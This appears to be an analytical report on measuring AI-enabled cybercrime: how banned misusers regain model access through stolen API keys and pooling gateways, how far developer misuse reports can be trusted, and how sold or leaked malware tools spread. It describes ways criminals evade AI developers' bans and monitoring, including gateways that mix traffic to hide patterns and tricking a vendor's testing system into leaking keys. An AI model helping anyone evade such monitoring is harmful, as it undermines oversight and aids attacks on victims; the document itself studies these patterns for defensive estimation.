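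The GTG-50029 case shows that harm can continue after an account is cut off. A hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, most of them connected with European politics. They used Claude to build a search engine for personal data, loaded it with tens of millions of records from these break-ins and older leaks, and put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Cutting off the hacktivist's stolen keys could stop them from improving the service with Claude, but could not take it offline or retrieve the data.

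### How banned users get back in

The race formula assumes that people open the accounts they lose to bans. Many criminals instead use other people's accounts, so a ban does them little harm. Anthropic reports that several criminal groups now work solely to obtain compromised access, selling keys and login sessions through brokers. A buyer can resell a stolen key or use it to get computing at someone else's expense, with the activity appearing to be the rightful owner's. Identity checks at sign-up are also less useful against stolen keys, because the owner has already passed them.

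Thieves find most of these keys where customers have accidentally exposed them, such as in public code and mobile apps. Some thieves attack AI companies directly. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys to several providers' models. The criminal's software then automatically switched to those keys, and in a follow-up campaign the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it.

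Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers the same trade from the victims' side, drawing on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies after break-ins. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that Mandiant saw some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in running "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and resell their use. Sugue describes one such service, which charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs.

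At that price, replacing accounts hardly deters a seller. Even if every ban cost a new $60 subscription, the six accounts needed per tool at a q of 1% would cost $360, less than the $400 that the ransomware seller GTG-5004 charged for one copy. At a q of 0.1%, the 51 accounts would cost about $3,060, which a seller could cover by selling eight copies. The real cost is probably lower, because a gateway can replace a banned key without charging the customer again.

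Pooling should also reduce d. If a gateway spreads one customer's requests over many keys, and each key carries requests from many customers, patterns that would reveal a malware project over several sessions become harder to see. A ban also interrupts the rightful owner's service, which gives the developer a reason to be careful about imposing one.

Criminals' use of stolen keys can be revealed by the bill, which goes to the keys' owner. Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, which a company is likely to notice. A seller working on a single tool would add far less, so checking bills mainly catches heavy use and large resellers.

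The scale of the trade is uncertain. Techzine reported that researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose organisers sold the access they gained. These sessions measure how hard criminals are looking for access, but not how many keys they obtained. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* noted Google's finding that black-market prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which Google attributes to growing demand. Bans may also have made working accounts scarcer, which would mean that monitoring was making criminals pay more, but the two explanations cannot be separated using the price alone.

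Some resellers sell fake access to AI models. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A seller who buys access from such a group may get a weaker model and lose their own accounts.

Banning a reseller's accounts can also affect many customers at once. Security Affairs described Xanthorox, which its makers promoted as a private AI built for malware and phishing. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial and open-source AI tools, and disabled accounts linked to the abuse. Developers couldn't find Xanthorox's customers individually because those customers had no accounts with them, but all the customers depended on the accounts behind the service. No developer could cut off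 the service's access to the open-source tools.

A banned user can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after OpenAI had acted against it. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may turn to different models at different stages of their work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, in August 2026 OpenAI closed the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and also blocked it from registering new ones. Blocking registrations makes it harder to return to ChatGPT but doesn't affect access to other models unless the companies share what they know.

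The estimate should count the accounts a seller can buy or steal across every provider whose model could do the job. Five is a cautious figure for a seller with access to a gateway.

### How far to trust the developers' reports

The best evidence that monitoring works comes from operations that developers stopped during development. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to develop a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Anthropic also closed the account behind about 70 fake news sites before the sites had built a genuine audience, though they had already published at least 8,913 articles.

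There is less time to intervene against malware than against a fake news site. The site needs months to attract readers, so a ban can come after thousands of articles and still prevent most of the harm, but malware is useful on the day it first works. We therefore can't estimate d for malware from the early successes against influence operations.

In a case closer to crimeware, Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believes the attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery may have prevented that. Google's discovery was of the exploit, so the case supports searching for malicious tools outside the platform more than it supports account bans.

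A ban can have benefits beyond the banned account. After banning the criminal who had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical indicators with partners. The tip about the Kenyan operator shows that such sharing can lead another company to ban an account. A count of banned accounts leaves out these benefits, so it may understate what monitoring achieves.

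Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic saw the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 building and running its tools, while Microsoft reported in July 2026 on how the group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Mandiant investigates after a break-in and can see what happened to the victim, but may not know which model helped or how often it refused.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence campaigns and no malware sellers. It also shows that a ban may remove only part of an operation, because staff who produce their own material could continue without ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, but much of its output was original work by local employees who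 apparently did not know who employed them.

The most serious gap is that ban counts don't show how much misuse goes undetected. The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse could be 90% of about 920 offending accounts or 10% of about 8,300. Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That may be right, but poor detection would also produce a lack of detected cases.

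Developers also report on themselves and choose which cases to publish. They have an interest in showing that they catch people, though Anthropic's accounts include unflattering details, such as a month of activity on stolen keys. Outsiders have corroborated parts of some cases. For example, the profiling system closely matched one that journalists at Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Such checks support what a developer says about the people it caught, but they don't show what share it missed.

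A developer could estimate that share by checking how many of the accounts named in outside tips its own systems had already flagged. If its systems had flagged 80 offenders, and 10 of the 20 accounts named by outsiders were among them, that would suggest it catches about half, and that there are roughly 160 offenders in all. The true total is probably higher, because careless offenders are easier for both the developer and outsiders to find.

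The more direct method is for outside testers to open accounts without the monitoring team's knowledge and imitate a seller's behaviour, using harmless stand-ins for the malware. They would record how many attempts each account made before it was banned, which gives d without relying on the criminals who happened to get caught. They would need to repeat the test with accounts that split up the work and with traffic mixed through a gateway, since d is probably much lower in those cases than for a single account openly asking for ransomware.

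## Estimate how many criminals a sold tool reaches

The harm from a tool that gets past refusals, filters and bans depends on its reach, the number of separate criminals who use it. Anthropic did not report any sales of GTG-5004's ransomware, so it may have gone to three customers or three hundred. Outsiders rarely see a seller's sales records, so they must infer reach from adverts, customer reviews, servers and traffic. Leaked copies need a separate estimate.

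### What each kind of evidence counts

| Evidence | What it counts | Why it can be too high | Why it can be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings | Products on offer | Many never sell, and some are frauds | Private sales have no public advert |
| Customer reviews | Purchases | Some people buy twice, and sellers can fake reviews | Many buyers leave no review |
| Prices | Sales, after dividing a seller's income by the price | The income may include other products | Buyers may have paid less than the advertised price |
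| Accounts on a rented service | Customers with access | Some never attack anyone | A whole gang may share one account |
| Active installations | Servers or web addresses running the tool | One customer may run hundreds | Researchers find only some of them |
| Victim traffic | Visits to pages that attack the visitor | The same person may visit repeatedly | Researchers see only some networks |

Victim traffic shows how heavily criminals use a tool, but a single busy customer can account for most of it. Reviews are usually the best starting point for counting users, because a market normally accepts them only from buyers, but they miss many sales. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) used reviews to estimate sales of all goods on AlphaBay, a large dark-web market, at about $223 million. According to a US government complaint, deposits over a similar period were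 about $450 million, a figure the researchers considered slightly too high.

Suppose a tool has 40 reviews. If half of all purchases led to a review, the seller made about 80 sales. If each buyer made 1.25 purchases on average, there were 64 buyers, and if three-quarters of them used the tool, it reached 48 people. Only the review rate has any data behind it here, so the estimate should be a range.

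Some customers also use a tool on behalf of others. Grier and colleagues describe services that bought web traffic, sent it to the Blackhole exploit kit, and installed programs their clients supplied. If one of the 48 users ran such a service for 30 clients, reach would rise to 78 without any further sales by the kit's author.

### What the 2012 exploit-kit study found

Grier and colleagues' study is still one of the most detailed attempts to work out who was using a set of criminal tools. They started with 77,353 malicious web addresses from Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites. Most appeared to belong to legitimate websites that had been hacked. These sites sent visitors through a chain of pages to a server that attacked their browsers.

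To find out which kit was on each server, the researchers grouped the final addresses by their format. Customers of the same kit run it on different domains, but the rest of the address follows the same pattern. The researchers identified most of the groups using the code of four kits, traffic recorded from live copies of others, and what other security researchers knew. They could not identify the kit behind two of the groups.

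The researchers identified the malware separately by running each program on an isolated Windows machine and redirecting its network traffic so that it could not reach anyone. Software then grouped the programs by the sites they tried to contact, the changes they made to the system and what they displayed on the screen. Analysts compared the larger groups with public reports to name the malware family, a set of variants of the same program. The researchers examined 10,308 programs. About half came from a second source that covered only the Blackhole and Phoenix kits, so the researchers left that half out when they compared the kits' popularity.

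Use was highly concentrated. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the domains that delivered attacks, and Incognito for 13%. Another 45% linked straight to a program file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit had been involved. Of the domains they could tie to a kit, Blackhole had about 55%, and the top two kits together had about 81%. The paper's summary attributes 92% of all the malicious addresses to nine kits, but in its count by domain, only about 47% of the starting domains led to an identifiable kit.

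At least 32 malware families spread through these browser attacks. Some arrived through direct links and several also spread in other ways, so all 32 may not have depended on kits. In the paper's breakdown of 17 popular families, ten appeared with at least one identified kit, nine of them with Blackhole. By contrast, 92% of the domains leading to the Incognito kit delivered a single family, the password stealer SpyEye.

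However, the number of families may not match the number of criminals. Criminals could buy SpyEye too, so Incognito's domains may have belonged to one SpyEye operator or to many. One operator could also spread several families.

Counting domains doesn't show how many customers a kit had either. The researchers found 1,075 domains running Blackhole over about seven weeks, but attack domains stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours. A customer who replaced a domain every 2.5 hours would have used nearly 500 in that time, so the 1,075 domains could belong to three very busy customers or to more than a thousand occasional ones. The variety of malware makes three unlikely, but the study gives a much better idea of which kits were popular than of how many people used them.

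The researchers estimated victim traffic from records of DNS lookups, the requests that turn a domain name into a network address. Internet providers store recent answers and reuse them, so many visits leave no record. To correct for this, the researchers measured how long after a stored answer expired the next lookup was recorded. For example, if answers last five minutes and recorded lookups are six minutes apart on average, the average wait after expiry is one minute. Visits therefore arrive about once a minute, about six times as often as the records show. The method assumes that visits arrive at random.

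Researchers estimated 47,250 lookups of attack pages over 60 days, 35% of them for domains spreading one malware family, ZeroAccess. They warned that these are not exact victim counts, because repeat visits inflate the total and about three-quarters of the data came from one American internet provider. The median hacked website had 30 lookups a day, while the busiest 1% each had more than 22,000.

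Grier and colleagues also mention that Blackhole broke into 9–14% of visitors' machines. They call this figure anecdotal because it comes from screenshots of the kit's management pages. Whoever published the screenshots may have picked a day when the rate was high, and the rate would have depended on how many visitors had outdated browsers. The figure is reasonable for an illustration, but it is not a measured average for Blackhole, let alone for other kits.

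### How market activity relates to attacks

An estimate of harm also depends on whether the tools that interest buyers most are the ones used in attacks. Allodi (2017) studied this in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, using a Russian-language market that he did not name. He spent about six months building a credible identity before the administrators admitted him, and could then see the market's records from July 2010 to April 2017.

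He found 38 packages containing 89 exploits, the pieces of code that break in through a software flaw. Some packages targeted the same flaws, so the 89 exploits covered only 57 different flaws. He left out sellers whom the market had banned or reported as cheats, so the results describe the market's more reliable sellers.

| Type of package | Number | Median price | Price range | Median number of exploits |
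|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit (about three weeks' rental) | 6 | $400 | $150–$2,000 | 7 |
| Malware with exploits built in | 6 | $1,250 | $420–$4,000 | 1 |
| Exploit sold separately | 26 | $3,000 | $100–$8,000 | 1 |

Kits were the cheapest way to get several exploits at once, and they needed the least skill. They also attracted more replies from other members, and half of them were still under discussion after more than 500 days, compared with about 220 days for the other two types. Products that sell for longer reach more criminals. At ten new customers a month, one that sells for 500 days would reach about 160 criminals, and one that sells for 220 days would reach about 70.

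Products may have sold for so long partly because sellers were slow to replace exploits. The median gap between new exploits for the same company's software was 175 days. Exploits typically went on sale three months after the flaw became public, and the median for those that first appeared in kits was 294 days. The delay for new exploits shrank by roughly 30% a year. Allodi suggests that criminals had little reason to hurry while old exploits still worked against the many people who had not installed updates.

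He then compared the market with records from the security company Symantec of flaws that criminals had exploited on a large scale. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 targeted flaws in those records. In his fullest statistical model, which also included the flaw's severity, doubling the number of replies to an advert was associated with roughly double the odds of large-scale attacks, and doubling the price with about half the odds.

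This is good evidence that cheap, much-discussed tools deserve the most attention, but it does not show that the sales caused the attacks. Symantec recorded which flaw attackers had exploited, but not whose code they used, so some attacks may have come from people who had never visited this market. A flaw in very common software would also attract both buyers and attackers. Only 12 of the exploits had not appeared in attacks, too few to measure the link's strength precisely. Allodi could not observe sales, and a reply to an advert may be a question, a complaint or a joke rather than a sign of a purchase.

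### Which parts of cybercrime people really buy

Van Wegberg and colleagues examined a broader trade, using listings and reviews from eight dark-web markets between 2011 and 2017, starting with the original Silk Road. They excluded drugs, which made up most of the business. They wanted to know which parts of cybercrime had become commodities, meaning standard goods that a buyer could get from any of several competing sellers without having to know or trust them.

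They divided common kinds of cybercrime into 13 components, such as malware, web hosting and cashing out (turning stolen accounts into money). They found offers for ten of them, but none for customer support, malware written in JavaScript, or code that alters a bank's web page on the victim's computer. Sales were very uneven across those ten.

| Component | Listings | Sellers | Minimum revenue | Average reviews per listing |
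|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashing out | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 | 19.5 |
| Malware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 | 7.9 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | 65 | $16,070 | 7.3 |
| Exploits | 115 | 75 | $17,603 | 11.6 |

Cashing out brought in about 93% of the revenue from goods and services for other criminals. Malware earned less than 1%, and its median price was about $5. Serious criminals didn't buy most of their tools on these markets. The FBI put ransomware revenue for 2016 at over $1 billion, while all ten components together earned only about $2 million on these markets that year.

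Part of the gap comes from the choice of markets. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous one-off sales are poorly suited to subscriptions and profit-sharing, so their data largely miss the rented services through which criminals get much of their malware. The gap may also exist because buying the parts doesn't make someone a successful criminal. The researchers favour this explanation, arguing that if anyone could build a ransomware business from purchased parts, the profits should have attracted many more buyers.

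The review counts give a rough minimum for reach. Malware listings averaged about eight reviews, but their median revenue of $22.90 and median price of $5.45 suggest that the typical listing made only about four sales. The same calculation gives about four sales for remote-access tools and three for exploits.

### Why sellers restrict copying

A program costs almost nothing to copy, so even the first customer could start selling copies in competition with the seller. A licence limited to one domain, like Phoenix's, gives the seller weak protection, because the customer has the files and might find a way around the limit. Hosted rentals like Blackhole's protect the seller better, because the files stay on the author's server.

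Sellers of crypters, which are tools that disguise malware, have a further reason to limit use. If many customers share the same disguise, antivirus companies see it more often and learn to recognise it sooner, and it then fails for everyone. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines crypter sales on a major Russian-language forum between January 2020 and August 2025. Customers could pay as little as $5 to disguise one file, while some sellers asked $8,000 to $12,000 a month for exclusive use of a disguise. Exclusive use limits that disguise to one customer, and the higher price compensates the seller for lost sales.

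Renting out a tool limits its reach by preventing unpaid copying, but also extends it because the lower starting price attracts people who could not afford to buy. One crypter seller charged $200 a week or $600 a month, and later offered the complete source code for $2,000, a little over three months' rent and a low price for something the buyer can resell. Jeannot and colleagues describe a group of buyers who paid $1,500 to $20,000 for source code or a whole business package, some of them to start their own service. After such a sale, the original seller's customer list no longer covers everyone the tool reaches.

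Ransomware developers often take a share of the ransom as payment. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) reports that LockBit, a large ransomware service, took 20% and let its affiliates keep 80%, and that blockchain payments were largely consistent with this split. A developer paid this way earns nothing from affiliates who never collect a ransom, and so has a reason to prefer a few capable affiliates to many who are unlikely to succeed.

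### How fraud between criminals shrinks the market

Buyers of crimeware cannot complain to the police if a seller takes their money and disappears. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009), a paper on chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools, compares this risk to a tax on every deal. If half the sellers of a $400 program deliver nothing, buyers spend an average of $800 for each copy that works. If 80% deliver nothing, they spend $2,000.

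This tax also drives out honest sellers. Buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one will pay only what an average product is worth to them. Sellers of the best products leave because that price is too low, so average quality falls and buyers lower their offers again. Herley and Florêncio show that in a simple model trade can stop altogether, even if every product is worth 50% more to buyers than to its seller.

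They also estimated how large the tax might be. They assumed that a stolen card number was worth $35 to a criminal and sold for $3.50, and that buyers wanted to double their money. If a fraction f of the cards on offer were fraudulent, a buyer's average profit would be 35(1 − f) − 3.50. Setting this equal to the $3.50 profit buyers wanted gives f = 80%. The $35 was a guess about how much fraud banks prevent, so the result shows only that the tax could be large.

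Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers. Organised groups would make most of the money in the upper tier, while newcomers and cheats would fill the open channels in the lower one. If they are right, public adverts greatly overstate sales in the lower tier and miss most of the upper tier. None of the studies they reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

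Later forums added protections. On Allodi's market, most sellers used an escrow service, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods. Moderators on the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied sometimes closed a seller's thread until the seller paid a deposit, usually $500 to $1,500. Fraud was still common there, and experienced members thought most crypter sellers were either cheats or below an acceptable standard.

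An unknown seller with an AI-made tool would face the same distrust. Some newcomers to the forum offered free trials or discounts in return for public reviews, which takes time and gives buyers a chance to find faults. A model that helps unskilled people write convincing but unreliable programs could make buyers even more suspicious, so that each new tool reaches fewer of them.

### Average reach and typical reach

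In crimeware markets, a few products get most of the customers, so the average number of users per tool is far higher than the number a typical tool has. For example, if 99 tools have two users each and one has 2,000, the average is about 22 users per tool, but the median is two.

The average is the right figure for estimating total harm if each user does about the same amount of damage. The median is a better guess for a single seller about whom nothing else is known. Multiplying the median by the 100 tools gives 200 users, which misses 91% of the total. Small samples tend to produce the same error. A researcher who picked ten of these tools at random would have a 90% chance of missing the most widely used one, and would then report an average of two.

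Because reach is skewed, a safeguard's effect also depends on which tools it stops. Stopping 80 of the 100 tools at random would prevent 80% of the use on average, but the actual result would depend almost entirely on whether the big tool was among them. If the safeguard stopped 80 small tools and missed the big one, the number of tools would fall by 80% but the number of users by only 7%. This is a realistic outcome, because a skilled and persistent seller is probably more likely both to get past the safeguards and to build a product that many people want.

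Real markets are also skewed, though less than the example. Just under 10% of the sellers that van Wegberg and colleagues studied earned 80% of the revenue, mostly from cashing out. Quality doesn't explain all of the difference. In *Go See a Specialist?*, van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues observed that one listing can sell in large numbers while an identical one does not. A seller's reputation may matter as much as the product, which would make it hard to predict a new tool's reach from its code.

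Even in such a concentrated market, an extra tool may gain fewer new users than the average tool. Anyone who could pay could rent Blackhole, so much of a rival kit's business may have come from people who would otherwise have done so. The exploit-kit market of 2012 was therefore probably closer to the saturated case than to the additive one.

### Whether the older figures still apply

The basic business has changed little. In 2025 criminals still chose between renting a tool and buying its code, worried about fraud, and advertised where outsiders could count the posts but not the sales. Jeannot and colleagues collected 491 discussion threads involving 1,058 users but could not verify transaction volumes.

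Criminals also continue to resell tools through other services. In one reported case, a separate malware-delivery service used a cheap crypter to disguise Lumma, the password stealer. That service might appear as one customer in the crypter's sales records, however many criminals it served.

Regular updates now seem to matter more, at least for crypters, which disguise malware from antivirus software. Some sellers changed their disguises every day or two, and one cheap service did so every four hours. Such frequent changes make a one-off copy less valuable and a subscription more attractive, so how many criminals a tool reaches depends increasingly on whether its seller stays in business. These intervals aren't directly comparable with Allodi's 175 days, which was the time between new exploits, not between changes to their disguise.

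Ransomware services provide the best recent counts of customers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak. It estimates that eight services had about 700 affiliates in total, assuming 150 for each of three services and 50 for each of the other five. An affiliate can be a group, and the paper also assumes that a third of affiliates are gangs of about ten people. If the rest worked alone, 700 affiliates would be about 2,800 people.

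A leak from LockBit shows that such counts can greatly overstate active use. In May 2025 somebody published the database behind the group's management panel, covering December 2024 to April 2025, after police action had damaged the group. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 user accounts, including the administrator's. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie" and was recruiting new affiliates through a $777 entry scheme. The database held 208 negotiation chats, but in many the victim never replied. Counting all 75 accounts as working extortionists would probably give far too high an estimate.

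The older findings are least reliable on how quickly sellers offer new exploits. If sellers in the 2010s were slow because exploits were hard to write, models that can find flaws and write exploits on their own should shorten the wait considerably. If they were slow because old exploits still worked on unpatched computers, as Allodi suggests, the change will be smaller. AI could also reduce a sold tool's reach, because buyers who can make or repair their own tools need sellers less, or increase it, because unskilled sellers can now offer products that once required a programmer.

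None of these studies separates AI-made tools from others, so estimates of their reach have to use figures from the wider market. For a seller with no reputation, about four users is a fair starting point, based on the typical dark-web listing, though those goods were much cheaper than GTG-5004's. Based on the ransomware figures, a well-run rented service might have 50 to 200 customers. An estimate should include both the low and high figures and state how likely a new tool is to become one of the few successful products, since that probability affects the average most. If most tools reach four users, the average is about six when one in 100 reaches 200 users instead, and about 24 when one in ten does.

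## Estimate how far a leaked tool spreads

Estimates of a sold tool's reach assume that the seller decides who gets it. If the tool leaks, anyone who finds a copy can use it without paying, change it, or sell it under a new name. Taking down the original rarely helps. For example, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently removed a complete malware framework soon after it appeared there, but Datadog Security Labs found that several people had already copied it.

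How far a tool spreads depends partly on what leaks. Someone with the source code can change any part of the tool but needs some skill to do so. A builder is a program that produces finished copies with the user's own settings, such as a ransom note, so it suits people who can't program. Exploit kits can also leak when they are used, because they send some of their code to every device they attack, and a researcher or a rival can save it.

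### How to make the estimate

An estimate of spread starts with two dates, the first known use by an outsider and the day when anyone could download the tool, because a tool may pass between groups in private long before it becomes public. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of them since at least March 2016.

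The next step is to count operators, the people or groups who choose their own targets, at regular intervals after the leak. Variants, or modified versions of the tool, need a separate count because one operator may make a dozen of them, and a dozen operators may all use the original. Shared control servers or payment addresses suggest that two attacks have the same operator. Shared code is much weaker evidence, because all operators start from the same leaked copy.

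Finally, compare the count with the tool's growth before the leak, since some later users might have obtained it anyway. If a tool had N₀ operators on the day it leaked and was gaining g a month, and it has N operators t months later, the leak added roughly:

E = N − N₀ − gt

If a tool had 10 operators when it leaked and was gaining one a month, it would have 22 a year later at that rate. If it has 40 instead, the leak added about 18. This estimate assumes that the earlier growth would have continued and that researchers were equally good at spotting operators before and after the leak. The second assumption often fails, because a public leak shows researchers what code to look for.

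### Leaked source code and builders

Zeus, a program that steals bank logins, sold for thousands of dollars before its source code became freely available in May 2011. Other criminals soon used the code to build competing products, including Ice IX and Citadel. Citadel's makers sold it as a kit for running botnets, which are networks of infected computers under common control. In June 2013, Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than 1,400 Citadel botnets. Even if each customer ran five of them, Citadel had about 280 customers. An estimate of a leaked tool's spread should therefore include the customers of products built on the code as well as the people who obtained the code itself.

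GameOver Zeus, which also appeared in 2011, should not count towards the leak's effect, although it is often listed among Zeus's descendants. US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev with running it, and investigators identify him as the author of the original Zeus, who would not have needed the leak to get the code.

Malware creators sometimes release their code themselves. Mirai infects routers, cameras and other connected devices, and uses them to flood websites with traffic. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mirai's creators posted its source code on a hacking forum in 2016, shortly after an attack on the website of security journalist Brian Krebs. Courts later convicted the creators, but that did not stop other people from using the code.

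Mirai is unusual because there are good measurements from before and after the release. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then settled at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, two months after the release. The paper also identified 33 groups of Mirai control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other.

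If each group of servers had its own operator, and there was only one operator before Mirai's code was released, the number of operators grew 33-fold while the peak number of infected devices only doubled or tripled. The operators were mostly competing for the same badly protected devices, which puts Mirai near the saturated case. Part of the increase in infections came from a variant that infected home routers in a new way.

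Later Mirai variants also have large victim counts, which are easy to misread. Famera and colleagues report that Satori infected more than 280,000 devices within 12 hours in December 2017 and peaked at almost 700,000. Adding that to Mirai's 600,000 would probably count many devices twice, since restarting a device clears Mirai and leaves the device open to the next variant. Their figure for another variant, Mukashi, of more than 100 million Zyxel storage devices is an estimate of how many it could attack, not how many it infected.

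By contrast, a few operators did enormous damage with EternalBlue, the best-known tool in the Shadow Brokers' release. It exploits a flaw in how Windows shares files, and the NSA had reportedly used it in secret for years. Four weeks after the leak, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread automatically between computers and infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had already released a patch. In June, EternalBlue also helped spread NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

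Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to install software that mines cryptocurrency. But two government-backed operators did most of the damage the leak is remembered for. When a tool spreads by itself, the number of people who obtain it is a poor guide to the harm it does, because one operator can infect hundreds of thousands of computers without choosing any of them.

The source code of Babuk, a ransomware program, leaked in September 2021. In May 2023 the security company SentinelOne reported that ten ransomware families had used it to attack servers that host many virtual computers. The versions based on Babuk emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so a count that ended six months after the leak would have missed them. Ransomware usually needs someone to run each attack, and each family may have had several affiliates doing this, so ten is a minimum for the number of criminals.

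A builder for LockBit's ransomware leaked in September 2022, well before the group's customer database did. In 2023 Kaspersky, another security company, examined 396 samples and traced 312 of them to leaked builders. Those 312 samples could have come from 300 criminals or a handful, because a builder makes a new sample every time someone runs it. Anyone with the builder could avoid paying LockBit its 20% share, but would not have the group's negotiation panel or its website for publishing stolen data.

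Leaked code can also help a group get started even if the group later replaces it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Gunra, a group first seen in April 2025, began with ransomware based on Conti, whose code had leaked three years earlier. Gunra wrote its own program after it started recruiting affiliates, and had claimed 32 victims by March 2026. A code comparison would link only Gunra's earlier attacks to the leak, even though the leak may have made the later ones possible.

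### How much malware code criminals reuse

The case histories show that some leaks produced many descendants, but not how common copying is. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) looked for copied passages in the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016. They had collected 516 from code-sharing sites, old hacker magazines and criminal forums, but discarded 11.6% because they could not test them or the code was fake, so some leaks are evidently useless.

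The researchers used two methods to find copied code. The first compared the structure of the code, which can reveal a copied passage even if someone has renamed everything in it. It found 7,655 matches in 115 programs written in C or C++, but the researchers checked them by hand and rejected 87% as false alarms, leaving 984 real matches. The second method compared the text itself and had far fewer false alarms, but missed passages that someone had edited.

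Most matches were short, with a median of 17 lines for the structural method, though a few very long ones raised that method's average to 112. The longest match was a 22,709-line tool for disguising programs, found in both a worm and a botnet program. Criminals also copied code that breaks into computers, lists of common passwords, and routines for shutting down antivirus software.

This is good evidence that malware authors reuse code, but not that leaks explain the reuse. Programs that shared code usually dated from within one to four years of each other, and Calleja and colleagues suggest that the same author, or groups working together, may have written them. Some authors may have bought the code. About 80% of the copied passages appeared in only two files, so most did not spread widely, at least within this collection.

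Code matching also misses much of the reused code. KINS, another bank-login stealer, is a close relative of Zeus, yet the study found only 37 matching passages between them, averaging 57 lines each. That is about 2,100 lines, or 2% of KINS's 89,460. The methods covered only some programming languages and missed many edited passages, so 2% is a minimum. A study that required, say, a 10% match before calling a program a descendant would have missed KINS.

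In the same study, Calleja and colleagues used a standard formula based on a program's length to estimate that Zeus took about 18 months' work by a team of ten. The formula comes from ordinary software projects, and the researchers trust it more for comparing programs than for exact figures. Even if the true figure were a fifth of that, the leak would have saved each new user about three years of one person's work.

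### Coruna's three known users

A tool can also spread without a public leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits in five chains. Each chain combines several exploits to take over a phone, and together the chains cover iOS versions 13.0 to 17.2.1. The researchers saw three different groups use the kit in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* dates the first sightings to February, July and December.

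The first user, a customer of a company that sells surveillance tools, used the kit against carefully chosen targets. Google captured only parts of the kit at that stage. The second user was UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group. (Google uses codes beginning with UNC for groups it has not fully identified.) UNC6353 hid the kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers, but sent it only to selected iPhone users in one area. It had the same exploits as the first user.

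The third group, UNC6691, operated from China and wanted money. It put the kit on very many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location. On one site the group mistakenly used a test version, which revealed the name Coruna and the internal names of the exploits. By then Google had the complete kit.

UNC6691 used the exploits to install a program that steals cryptocurrency, partly by searching the victim's notes and images for the phrases that unlock a wallet. The exploits were documented in detail in native English, while this program logged its activity in Chinese, so someone had probably added it to an existing kit. Google thought a language model might have written some of the program's comments. If so, refusing to write exploits would not have prevented these attacks, because the criminals already had the exploits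 and needed only an ordinary-looking program to go with them.

It is not known how the Coruna kit got from one group to the next. Google thinks its spread points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, but did not observe a sale. There is more evidence about its origin. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) cites two former employees of L3Harris, a US military contractor, who said that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit.

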